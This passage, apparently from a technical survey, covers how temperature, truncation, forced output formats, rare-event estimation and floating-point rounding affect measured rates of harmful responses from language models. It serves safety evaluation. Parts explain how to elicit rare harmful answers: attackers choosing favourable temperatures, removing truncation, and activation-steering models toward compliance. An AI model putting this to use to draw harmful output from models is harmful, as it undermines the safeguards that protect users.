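
For a one-token answer, reweighting works well enough. In the table above, moving the 1% behaviour from T = 1 to T = 2 gives its responses a weight of 9.13 and the others a weight of 0.92. The estimate has the correct average, 9.1%, but about ten times the variance of responses drawn directly at T = 2. (Reweighting in the opposite direction can make a rare behaviour easier to measure.)

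Reweighting is less efficient for long responses because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. The average weight is always 1, and the average squared weight, called the second moment, measures how uneven the weights are. Dividing the number of reweighted responses by the second moment gives roughly the number of directly sampled responses that would provide the same precision. If each token multiplies the second moment by 1.02, regardless of the preceding text, the second moment over L tokens is 1.02^L.

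| Tokens in the response | Second moment of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 400 million |

With 1,000 tokens, the evaluator would need about 400 million responses at one temperature to match a single response at the other. If the model chose every token from three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a change as small as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.78 would give a factor of 1.02 per token. Real models give many tokens a probability near 1, and those tokens contribute much less, but a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens.

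The failure is also easy to miss. If the logarithm of the weight is roughly normally distributed, a typical 1,000-token response in this example has a weight of about 0.00005. Extremely rare responses with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. A sample of a few thousand responses will almost certainly contain none of them, so the reweighted rate will be far too low. An evaluator can detect this by averaging the sampled weights. If the average is far below 1, the estimate is unusable.

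Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this warning sign and adds no information. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies the weights after each token instead of at the end, as part of a method for tempering whole responses. For an ordinary change of temperature, drawing new responses at the temperature of interest is simpler and takes about the same compute per response.

### Truncation can make a rate exactly zero

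Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the race begins, which is equivalent to giving them infinite arrival times. With p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), top-k with k = 2 removes token 3 and raises the probabilities of the other two to 2/3 and 1/3. The race still samples exactly from this new policy. But if a harmful answer can only begin with token 3, its probability of starting falls from 10% to zero, and an evaluator can't detect that the untruncated model gives such answers, however many truncated responses they sample.

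Truncation can also raise a rate, because it shares the removed probability among the remaining tokens. If token 2 begins a harmful answer, its rate rises from 30% to 33%.

A small change in the settings can remove a token entirely. Top-p with p = 0.95 keeps all three tokens at T = 1, because the probabilities of the first two add up to only 0.90. At T = 0.5 they add up to 0.978, so top-p removes token 3. If the software truncates before it applies the temperature, token 3 remains, with probability 2.2%. Two programs with the same listed settings can therefore implement different policies, so the evaluator has to know the order of the two steps.

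Truncation excludes nearly all the long responses the original policy would write. Suppose it discards an average of 1% of the probability at each step. An untruncated response of 1,000 tokens then has about a 0.004% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no discarded token. The measured rate can still be similar, because the excluded responses may have close equivalents that remain possible. But reweighting can't recover the untruncated rate, because the truncated policy never produces the excluded responses.

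Truncation can still be a reasonable choice. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) notes that top-p samples don't follow the model's original distribution, but finds that they can resemble human text more closely in how many different words they use. Providers often recommend truncation for reasons like this. If users get the truncated policy, its rates describe what they experience.

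### Forced output formats

Evaluators and developers often require a response in a fixed format, such as JSON or a database query, so that a program can read it. *Grammar-constrained decoding* enforces the format by removing every next token that would make a valid result impossible. It then rescales the remaining probabilities and samples as usual. Every response is valid, but the relative probabilities of valid responses are no longer those of the original model.

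*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model writes five binary digits, and all 32 strings are equally likely. The format accepts 00000 and every string that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the format only ruled out invalid strings, each valid one would have probability 1/17, or about 6%. But both digits are allowed at the first step, so the software picks 0 half the time, and after that only 0 is allowed. The string 00000 therefore appears 50% of the time.

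As with temperature, the distortion arises because the software rescales probabilities at every step without accounting for what can follow. *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that constrained decoding divides a valid response's original probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. This greatly inflates the probability of a response that passes through steps where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens.

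*Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, by Park, Wang and colleagues, shows this effect in Mixtral 8x7B. Asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. When the decoder enforced the format from the example above, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the decoder often chose 0 as the first digit, after which the format allowed only 00000. An evaluator who measured instruction-following this way would blame the model for a failure the decoder caused.

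*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that speculative decoding has the same distortion when combined with a format constraint. The method still reproduces its target distribution, but that target is the masked distribution.

### Correcting for the format

*Grammar-aligned decoding* aims to sample from the model's own distribution restricted to valid responses. Park and colleagues multiply each next-token probability by the expected future grammaticality, which is the chance that the model would finish with a valid response if left unconstrained after that token. In the binary example, this chance is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 if the first digit is 0, and 1 if the first digit is 1. The two digits have weights of 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32, which rescale to the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

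For a real model, nobody can compute this chance exactly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with an estimate of 1 for every token the format allows, so its first draw is the same as ordinary constrained decoding. After each response, it works backwards through the text and subtracts the probability the model gave to forbidden tokens. If the first binary string is 00000, the estimate after 0 drops to the correct value of 1/16, and the next draw has the right distribution. If the first string begins with 1, the estimate after 0 stays at 1, and the next draw is as biased as before.

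The estimates converge slowly to the true values. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per task from Mistral 7B and compared each method's average with the target. ASAp reduced the sum of squared errors from 2.26 to 1.24 over 15 string-programming tasks. The error fell from 1.85 to 0.80 over 15 tasks on bit-level arithmetic, but rose from 0.11 to 0.16 over six sentence-parsing tasks. On some tasks, ASAp had barely improved after 2,000 samples. Early responses remain biased, so an average over the whole run isn't exact.

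Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model in advance, using 1,000 unconstrained responses for each format, to predict whether a partial text will lead to a valid result. They measured the remaining distortion by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Their best versions had between a fifth and a quarter of the distortion of ordinary constrained decoding, and about a tenth of that of ASAp. These versions took at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary constrained decoding, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The method is still approximate, so rates measured with it may keep some bias.

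Rejection sampling is exact and needs no training. The evaluator lets the model respond freely and discards invalid responses. This takes an average of 1.25 attempts per valid response if 80% are valid, but becomes impractical if only one in a million is, since it then takes an average of a million attempts.

In a safety evaluation, a forced output format can hide refusals even if the sampling method perfectly corrects the bias the format introduces. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in ordinary prose 90% of the time and otherwise returns the requested JSON. If the format has no place for a refusal, every valid response complies, so constrained decoding, grammar-aligned decoding and rejection sampling all give a refusal rate of 0%. That figure is right for a product that forces the format. An evaluator who wanted JSON only to make grading easier should let the model answer freely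 and grade the text afterwards.

### Which temperature should a safety rate refer to?

Developers don't always state a temperature. *Section 6*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the standard configuration for the model's capability tests as maximum reasoning effort, default sampling and an average over five trials. Under "Model evaluations" in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic states that the tests used the final version of the model with its safeguards unless otherwise specified, but gives no temperature or truncation setting there. "Default sampling" identifies the policy that most users get, but an outsider can't reproduce it elsewhere without the temperature and truncation values.

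Some recent models no longer let users choose the temperature or truncation settings. Temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* adds that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 with these settings still succeed, because the settings are "silently ignored". An evaluation script that requests temperature 0 would then get ordinary random samples and no error message. An evaluator who compares temperatures 0.2 and 1 would find no difference and might conclude that the model's safety doesn't depend on temperature. Earlier restrictions were easier to notice. For example, a request to Sonnet 4.5 that sets both temperature and top-p returns an error, according to Anthropic's migration guide for its Claude 4.5 models.

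The best choice for a headline safety rate is the deployed policy, with the temperature, truncation and format that users get by default. No other setting correctly predicts how many harmful responses a million users will see. Greedy decoding hides every behaviour that is possible but isn't the model's first choice. It takes little compute and seems reproducible, but saved seeds offer much the same reproducibility at the deployed temperature.

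If users can change the temperature, a rate measured at one temperature isn't enough, because an attacker will pick whichever setting works best. The evaluator should also test the highest and lowest permitted values and a few in between. If the model's weights are public, the provider can't enforce any setting, so the tests should include temperature 1 without truncation. Recommended truncation settings may prevent behaviour that anyone can restore by turning truncation off.

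Equal temperatures don't guarantee equal randomness across models, although some evaluators may prefer a common temperature for fairness. If two models are identical except that one produces logits half as large, the one with smaller logits behaves at temperature 0.5 exactly as the other does at temperature 1. Training can change the scale of the logits. Testing each model at its own default temperature at least compares the products that people use.

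Evaluation reports should also state the maximum response length, because it is part of the stopping rule. Larsen cut responses off after 512 tokens, and *ReasonBENCH* used limits of 200 to 800 tokens on most tasks. With those limits, a model that reasons for 2,000 tokens before complying or refusing would be cut off before it did either.

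## Can exact sampling measure very rare behaviour?

A model that answers a million requests a day will show a one-in-a-million behaviour about once a day. An evaluator who draws a few thousand responses will almost certainly miss it. Spreading out the responses barely helps, because an exact sampler has to produce the behaviour as rarely as the policy does. To do better, the evaluator has to deliberately favour the behaviour and correct for that afterwards, search for likely examples, or extrapolate from less rare cases.

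### How many responses it takes

If a behaviour has probability p, n independent responses all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be at most 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3/p.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to find that a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses requires about 300 responses. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000, and more if rounding prevents the sampler from drawing very unlikely tokens.

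By the same formula, if none of n independent responses shows the behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Finding no cases in 1,000 responses is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 cases a day at a million requests a day.

Measuring the rate takes many more responses than seeing the behaviour once. With n responses and a rate of p, the standard error is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of the rate. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 examples of the behaviour, which takes about 100/p responses. This agrees with Cooper and colleagues' estimate that a rate of 0.001 takes about 100,000 responses to measure reliably.

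Large samples find behaviour that small ones miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's greedy response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

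Grading errors may explain part of the increase. If a grader wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the grader and acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. For very rare behaviour, someone has to check the flagged responses by hand.

### What an exact sampler can save

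The ceiling on pass@k means that k responses from an exact sampler have at most a kp probability of showing the behaviour at least once. A 95% chance therefore requires at least 0.95/p responses, however the sampler makes them depend on one another. Independent sampling needs about 3/p, so dependence can reduce the number of responses by at most a factor of about three. For a 1-in-100,000 behaviour, the best possible exact sampler would need 95,000 responses.

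To reach that minimum, the sampler must never produce two examples of the behaviour together, and an evaluator who has seen no examples can't check this. A lattice sample with no examples is therefore hard to interpret. The 3/n limit fails if the behaviour lies in an unlucky pattern, as in the earlier example where ten lattice responses miss a 10% behaviour 90% of the time. The limit holds for stratified responses because they never miss the behaviour more often than independent ones do.

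The factor of three is the saving for seeing the behaviour once. If the behaviour fills a single interval, a lattice can save more when measuring its rate, but the measurement still takes several times 1/p responses.

### Drawing from a different distribution

*Importance sampling* draws responses from a *proposal*, a distribution that produces the behaviour more often than the policy does. Let g(y) be the proposal's probability of response y. Each response gets the weight π(y)/g(y), as when reweighting between temperatures, and the estimated rate is

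(1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) × π(yᵢ)/g(yᵢ).

As before, this is unbiased if the proposal gives nonzero probability to every response the policy can produce that shows the behaviour.

In the following example, a policy has two harmful answers, A and B, with a combined probability of 0.001. The table compares two proposals.

| Response | Policy | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
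| Harmful answer A | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0008 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 8 |
| Safe answers | 0.999 | 0.50 | 1.998 | 0.4999 | 1.998 |

Under the good proposal, half of the responses are harmful and each harmful response counts as 0.002, so the estimate averages 0.001, the true rate. With 100 responses, its standard error is 10% of that rate. Independent sampling would need about 100,000 responses for the same precision.

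The poor proposal also covers both answers, so its estimate is unbiased too. But 100 responses have a 99% chance of containing no B. The evaluator will then report a rate of about 0.02%, with a standard error of only 0.002 percentage points, although the true rate is 0.1%. In the other 1% of cases, a single B raises the estimate to about 8%, which brings the average over many runs up to the true rate.

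The check suggested for temperature, averaging the weights of all responses, doesn't catch this error. Without any B, the average weight is about 0.999 instead of 1, because the missing answer is a very small part of the policy's distribution.

The ideal proposal is the policy's own distribution restricted to responses with the behaviour. Every weight would then equal p, and one response would give the exact rate. But calculating that weight requires knowing p, so in practice evaluators look for a proposal close to this ideal.

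### Steered models as proposals

Angell and colleagues build proposals by *activation steering*. They average a model's activations over unsafe examples, subtract the average over safe ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model generates text. This makes harmful answers more likely without any training.

Two adjustments keep the weights from becoming too uneven. At each token, the software can mix in some of the original model's probabilities, which guarantees the proposal can produce any text the original can. It can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, so that only those tokens affect the weight. The researchers used a tenth of the prompts to choose how strongly to steer, how much of the original model to mix in, and when to switch.

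For most of the harmful requests, 1,000 steered responses gave an estimate close to the one from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that steering reduces the number of responses needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

These comparisons can't test the method on the rarest behaviour. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 appears only about ten times in 10,000 responses, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also left out requests that drew no harmful response in the ordinary sample. For one request, they estimate Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible sample could confirm. If the steered model missed a common way of giving that answer, the true probability could be far higher.

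The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most closed models. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

### How close do current proposals get?

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how closely a proposal's examples resemble the policy's own. Researchers at Transluce drew 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens to each of 20 prompts from a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. They used text patterns to find behaviours such as swearing, mentioning goblins or including a Chinese character. This gave them 21 tasks with known rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and genuine examples for each.

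A method takes the model and a function that detects the behaviour, and must return a sampler. The sampler must generate responses and calculate its probability of producing any given response. At least 10% of its responses must show the behaviour, and generating each response may take at most twice as much compute as generating an ordinary one.

The benchmark's software draws 1,024 responses to check the hit rate. A sampler that fails gets the poor score of one that always returns the same text. The others get two scores, both KL divergences, for which zero is perfect:

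- **Coverage** (forward KL) uses 250 genuine examples that the method hasn't seen. It rises if the sampler makes them less probable than they should be.
- **Realism** (reverse KL) uses up to 128 of the sampler's own examples. It rises if the sampler favours examples that the original model would hardly ever write.

Xun and colleagues then compare these scores with the number of model runs each method needed to build its sampler. No method produced an accurate sampler with few runs. Steering and specially written system prompts improved little after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples matched them after about a million, but those examples first have to be found by ordinary sampling. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier papers clearly outperformed fine-tuning.

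On one task, the model had to swear while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged". Fine-tuning with 3.7 million runs gave a coverage score of 3.1, while the best method for selecting a system prompt gave 25.1 with 19,000 runs. A score of 25.1 means that a typical genuine example is about 80 billion times less probable among the sampler's examples than it should be.

Coverage also determines how many responses importance sampling needs, which is roughly

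e^KL / (hit rate).

With a hit rate of 10%, a coverage score of 3.1 requires about 220 responses, and a score of 25.1 requires about 800 billion. With too few responses, the estimate is usually too low, as in the example with answer B. Xun and colleagues tested this with 960 responses per sampler. The samplers that needed fewer than 960 had a median error of about −7%. The others mostly underestimated the rate, and their error grew with the number of responses they needed.

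On these tasks, plain sampling would often have measured the rate better for the same computation. At its largest budget, about 4 million runs, fine-tuning gave estimates wrong by a factor of about four on average. Four million ordinary responses would contain about 40 examples of a 1-in-100,000 behaviour, which would give a standard error of about 16% of the estimated rate. A trained sampler may still be useful to someone who wants many examples to study.

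Steering did worse here than Angell and colleagues' results would suggest. It always reached the required hit rate for swearing and Chinese characters but never for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT. Steering may work unusually well for harmful compliance because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses.

Prompting and steering also scored poorly on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two behaviours that a language model had to grade, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so long chains of reasoning will probably be harder still.

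### Approaching the behaviour in steps

An evaluator who can grade how close a response comes to the behaviour can also use *multilevel splitting*, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps that each have a 10% chance.

The software draws ordinary samples, keeps the most severe tenth, and generates new samples that are at least as severe. It repeats this until it reaches the target behaviour, then multiplies the fractions that passed at each step. With 1,000 samples at each of six levels, the total is 6,000, although each new sample above a threshold usually takes several attempts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies this approach in a method called RARETRAP, which chooses the thresholds as it runs.

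A suitable grade is hard to find. Xun and colleagues argue that most unwanted behaviours have no natural intermediate stage (a response either contains a slur or doesn't), so PosteriorBench gives methods only yes/no labels.

### Adding up probabilities instead of sampling

For some behaviours, an evaluator can find the likely examples by search and add up their exact probabilities. Cooper and colleagues do this for memorised text. They give the model a passage from its training data and calculate how likely the model is to reproduce the text that follows almost word for word.

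Computing the probability of one exact continuation takes a single pass through the network, but there are far too many near-copies to check each one. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion near-copies with up to two substitutions from a vocabulary of 32,000, but most have almost no probability. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B assigns three such continuations probabilities of 0.148, 0.143 and 0.067, so it produces a near-copy at least 35.8% of the time.

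The method finds such continuations by beam search:

1. It extends each partial text by the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. It keeps the 20 most probable partial texts and repeats the first step.
3. At the last token, it keeps all the candidates, up to 800, and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original.

The candidates are all different and their probabilities are exact, so the sum of those probabilities is a provable lower bound on the true rate for a policy that uses top-k with k = 40. Beam search doesn't sample from the policy, but that causes no bias because the method never estimates a rate from how often a text appears.

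For another *Gatsby* passage, the method put a lower bound of about 1% on the probability that Llama 2 7B generates a near-copy, which is 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. The method took about as much computation as drawing 20 ordinary samples, and 20 such samples contained no near-copies. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 1.42% of passages with probability of at least 0.001 when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% when near-copies counted too.

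A low bound doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, because the search may have missed most of the outputs that show it. The method works for memorised text because a few continuations account for much of the probability. A harmful answer can have millions of possible wordings, each with a tiny probability, so the probabilities of 800 of them might add up to almost nothing.

### Rare responses and rare prompts

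A behaviour can be rare in two ways. One model might misbehave once in a million responses to any prompt, while another might always misbehave on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Both have the same overall rate, and a test with one response to each of a million random prompts is equally likely to detect either. But a test with a million responses to a single random prompt would detect the first model's misbehaviour 63% of the time and would almost never detect the second's.

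The exact samplers described so far spread out responses to one prompt, so they can't find rare prompts, and neither can steering. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times and found that rewording could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate for one request about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in 8 million, but the rewording with the highest estimate reached 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps, though in ordinary sampling the highest-rated rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner.

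*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied only how rare an output is across prompts. The researchers used temperature 0, so each prompt had one response, and drew prompts from artificial distributions such as random English words. The task was to estimate how often a particular token was the model's first choice, when the true rate was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The researchers ran the model 4.3 billion times to find the true rates, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

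Researchers have compared importance sampling over prompts with a method that extrapolates from the network's internal activations. The second method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did better overall.

A later test on the same small models weakens that conclusion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton's error measure can't handle an estimate of zero. The earlier comparison therefore adjusted each method's outputs using the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't know. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

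The activation method usually overestimated instead. Parulekar and Liu's method, a form of multilevel splitting on activations, was less biased, but its errors varied more. It generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older activation method did best when underestimates counted much more. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

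### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combine both kinds of rarity. They measure each test prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, then forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, their method assumes that

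−log Q(n) = C × n^(−s),

where C and s are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test prompts.

For example, suppose Q is 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer, Q reaches about 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000. A developer could therefore predict a serious failure even if every test prompt looked nearly safe.

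Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they varied the sample sizes more widely, using 100–1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000–90,000 new ones, 72% were. The average error in these wider tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

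Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, because the researchers could calculate it in a single pass. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead sampled responses and looked for a keyword. 75% of the time, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's probability would exceed one half.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of the fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good agreement. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared on both sides, which makes the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

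All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which will not be true when attackers adapt. The forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve beyond the data, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of this shape are unreliable. It proposes that evaluators commit in advance to checks, including whether the curve fits and whether the result holds with a different cut-off for the tail.

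Extrapolation has one safety advantage. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that importance sampling and multilevel splitting deliberately cause many failures during a test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. For example, an agent with access to real tools could cause damage. The paper instead fine-tunes models so that extrapolation predicts their worst failures more accurately. But fine-tuning creates a new policy, so the improved forecasts apply only if the developer deploys the fine-tuned model.

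## Does real serving software sample exactly?

Serving software comes close enough to exact sampling for most measured rates. The earlier proofs assume numbers with unlimited digits, but a computer keeps only 24 significant binary digits in a 32-bit floating-point number and 53 in a 64-bit one. The resulting rounding can prevent a very unlikely token from ever being sampled, and can make the same seed produce different text. Software bugs can distort a rate much more than rounding can.

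### How 32-bit noise cuts off the race

An unlikely token wins a race only if its exponential number is very small. Software computes that number as −log U, so U has to be very close to 1. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so the smallest possible draw is about 2⁻²⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁸. A token with probability p therefore can't arrive before time 2⁻²⁴/p, which is about 60 for a one-in-a-billion token. Such a token almost never wins, because the winning time exceeds 60 with probability e⁻⁶⁰.

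In June 2026, vLLM's developers added an option for 64-bit noise, with a test showing that 32-bit noise can miss very unlikely tokens. The test draws 100,000 samples from a distribution with one likely token and 262,144 unlikely ones, each with a probability of about 1.25 in a billion. Together, the unlikely tokens should be sampled 32.8 times on average. They were never sampled with 32-bit noise and were sampled 32 times with 64-bit noise.

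The vLLM sampler leaves this option off by default. The software also has to draw the number in 64 bits from the start. One version of vLLM's code drew a 32-bit number and then converted it, which can't restore the missing values.

JAX, a numerical library from Google, has the same limit. According to its documentation, the largest possible Gumbel noise is about 16 by default, so a token whose log-probability is 20 below that of the most likely token has almost no chance of being sampled. The documentation also states that default sampling is biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷. A high-precision mode lowers that threshold to about 10⁻¹⁴ but roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling.

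### When the cutoff can change a rate

Suppose the software raises every draw below the cutoff c = 2⁻²⁴ to c. A token with a small probability p then wins with probability of about

(p + c) × e^(−c/p).

The p term comes from draws above the cutoff and the c term from the draws that the software raised.

| Token's probability | Wins, as a share of the correct number |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.8% |
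| 1 in 10 million | 88% |
| 1 in 100 million | 2% |
| 1 in a billion | Practically 0 |

The cutoff applies to single tokens, not whole responses. If a response has twelve tokens, each with probability 10%, its total probability is one in a trillion, but the race still samples each token correctly. A behaviour is too rare to sample correctly only if it depends on individual tokens as unlikely as those in the last rows of the table.

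Such tokens can still matter when there are many of them. If the lost tokens have a combined probability of at most ε at each step, an exactly sampled response of L tokens would include one with probability at most Lε, so no rate can change by more than Lε. With ε at one in a million, the limit is 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 tokens. With the 0.033% in vLLM's artificial test, it would be 3.3 points for 100 tokens. Top-k or top-p usually removes such tokens before the race, and then the cutoff changes nothing.

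Methods that use the network's probabilities directly, such as importance sampling, can estimate a positive rate for behaviour that a 32-bit sampler never produces. That estimate may be better for a safety evaluation, since anyone who runs the same model with 64-bit noise could see the behaviour.

### How arithmetic sampling runs out of digits

Arithmetic sampling has a tighter limit, because it generates a whole response from one uniform number u. After choosing a token with probability p, it rescales u to u′ = (u − l)/p, which uses up −log₂ p of u's binary digits. A token with probability 1/2 uses one digit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 uses ten. A 64-bit floating-point u has 53 digits, so it runs out once the text so far has a probability of about 2⁻⁵³. If tokens use half a digit each on average, this happens after about 106 tokens, or about 48 with a 32-bit u.

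Suppose a model chooses between A and B with equal probability at every step. Each rescaling removes the first binary digit of u. After 53 tokens, u′ is exactly 0, and the sampler picks A from then on. When the probabilities aren't powers of two, rounding errors fill the empty digits. These errors may look random, but they aren't guaranteed to give the later tokens the right distribution.

The evaluator can avoid this by replacing u′ with a fresh random number before its digits run out, for example after using 30 of them. The later tokens then have the right probabilities again. This loses little of the even spacing, because spacing 16 responses evenly mainly controls the first four digits.

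### Why the same seed can give different text

Rounding also affects the network's logits. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on how many requests the server is processing together (the batch size). The batch size varies with other users' traffic, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason the same request gets different answers. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.

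The researchers asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they switched to *batch-invariant kernels*, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

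Changing the GPU can change the text too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of seven matrix multiplications on three types of GPU. With standard routines and 32-bit arithmetic, none of the seven gave identical results on all three.

They also found a cause unrelated to hardware. The Llama 3.2 prompt template inserts the current date, so a test that runs past midnight uses two different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different outputs on different GPUs.

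A small change in the logits changes the sampled token only if the leading candidates are nearly tied after the random numbers are applied. But one changed token can alter everything after it, so even two copies of the same model may produce different responses from the same random numbers. Sharing random numbers then saves fewer samples than it would with exact arithmetic.

Each request also has to keep its own random numbers. Servers move requests between positions in a batch as others finish, so if the software ties the random numbers to the position, a seeded request can receive another request's numbers halfway through. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing the random number generator's state with each request.

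### What repeatable output costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest order for each batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds by default, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving program, built on the same work.

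The slowdown can be greater on larger models. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of up to 74% in tokens generated per second. The slowdown can also affect requests that don't need repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when only one request in a batch of 11 needed it, processing the whole batch with the slower kernels cut the batch's speed by 56%.

*LLM-42* instead generates text at full speed, periodically checks it with a fixed calculation, and goes back if a token differs. *MarginGate* (2026) checks only the tokens where the model's top choices are so close that rounding could change their order. Its tests use greedy decoding.

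*CoRun* pads every batch to the same size with dummy requests, so the order of additions doesn't depend on traffic. It also processes each prompt separately before generation starts. On three large models, it generated 15–324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. It suits evaluations that keep hundreds of requests running. With only one active request, however, it was slower than those kernels when the padded batch size was above 64.

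Zhao and colleagues prove that *CoRun* gives the same text for a given seed if the hardware, software and model setup stay the same. Their practical test is weaker evidence. It compared 32 prompts run alone and in a batch, but generated at most eight tokens for each, which is too few to catch a divergence as late as the one in the Feynman responses, which began at the 103rd token.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues fix the order of additions in the model's main matrix calculations so that the results match across GPUs. These calculations gave identical results on all three GPU types tested. Other parts of the model still use ordinary routines, so responses may still differ between GPUs.

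### Lost reproducibility is not a biased rate

A run that nobody can repeat exactly may still estimate the right rate, because responses sampled with fresh random numbers are supposed to differ. Greedy decoding is more fragile because the score on each prompt depends on a single response.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations. The standard deviation was zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

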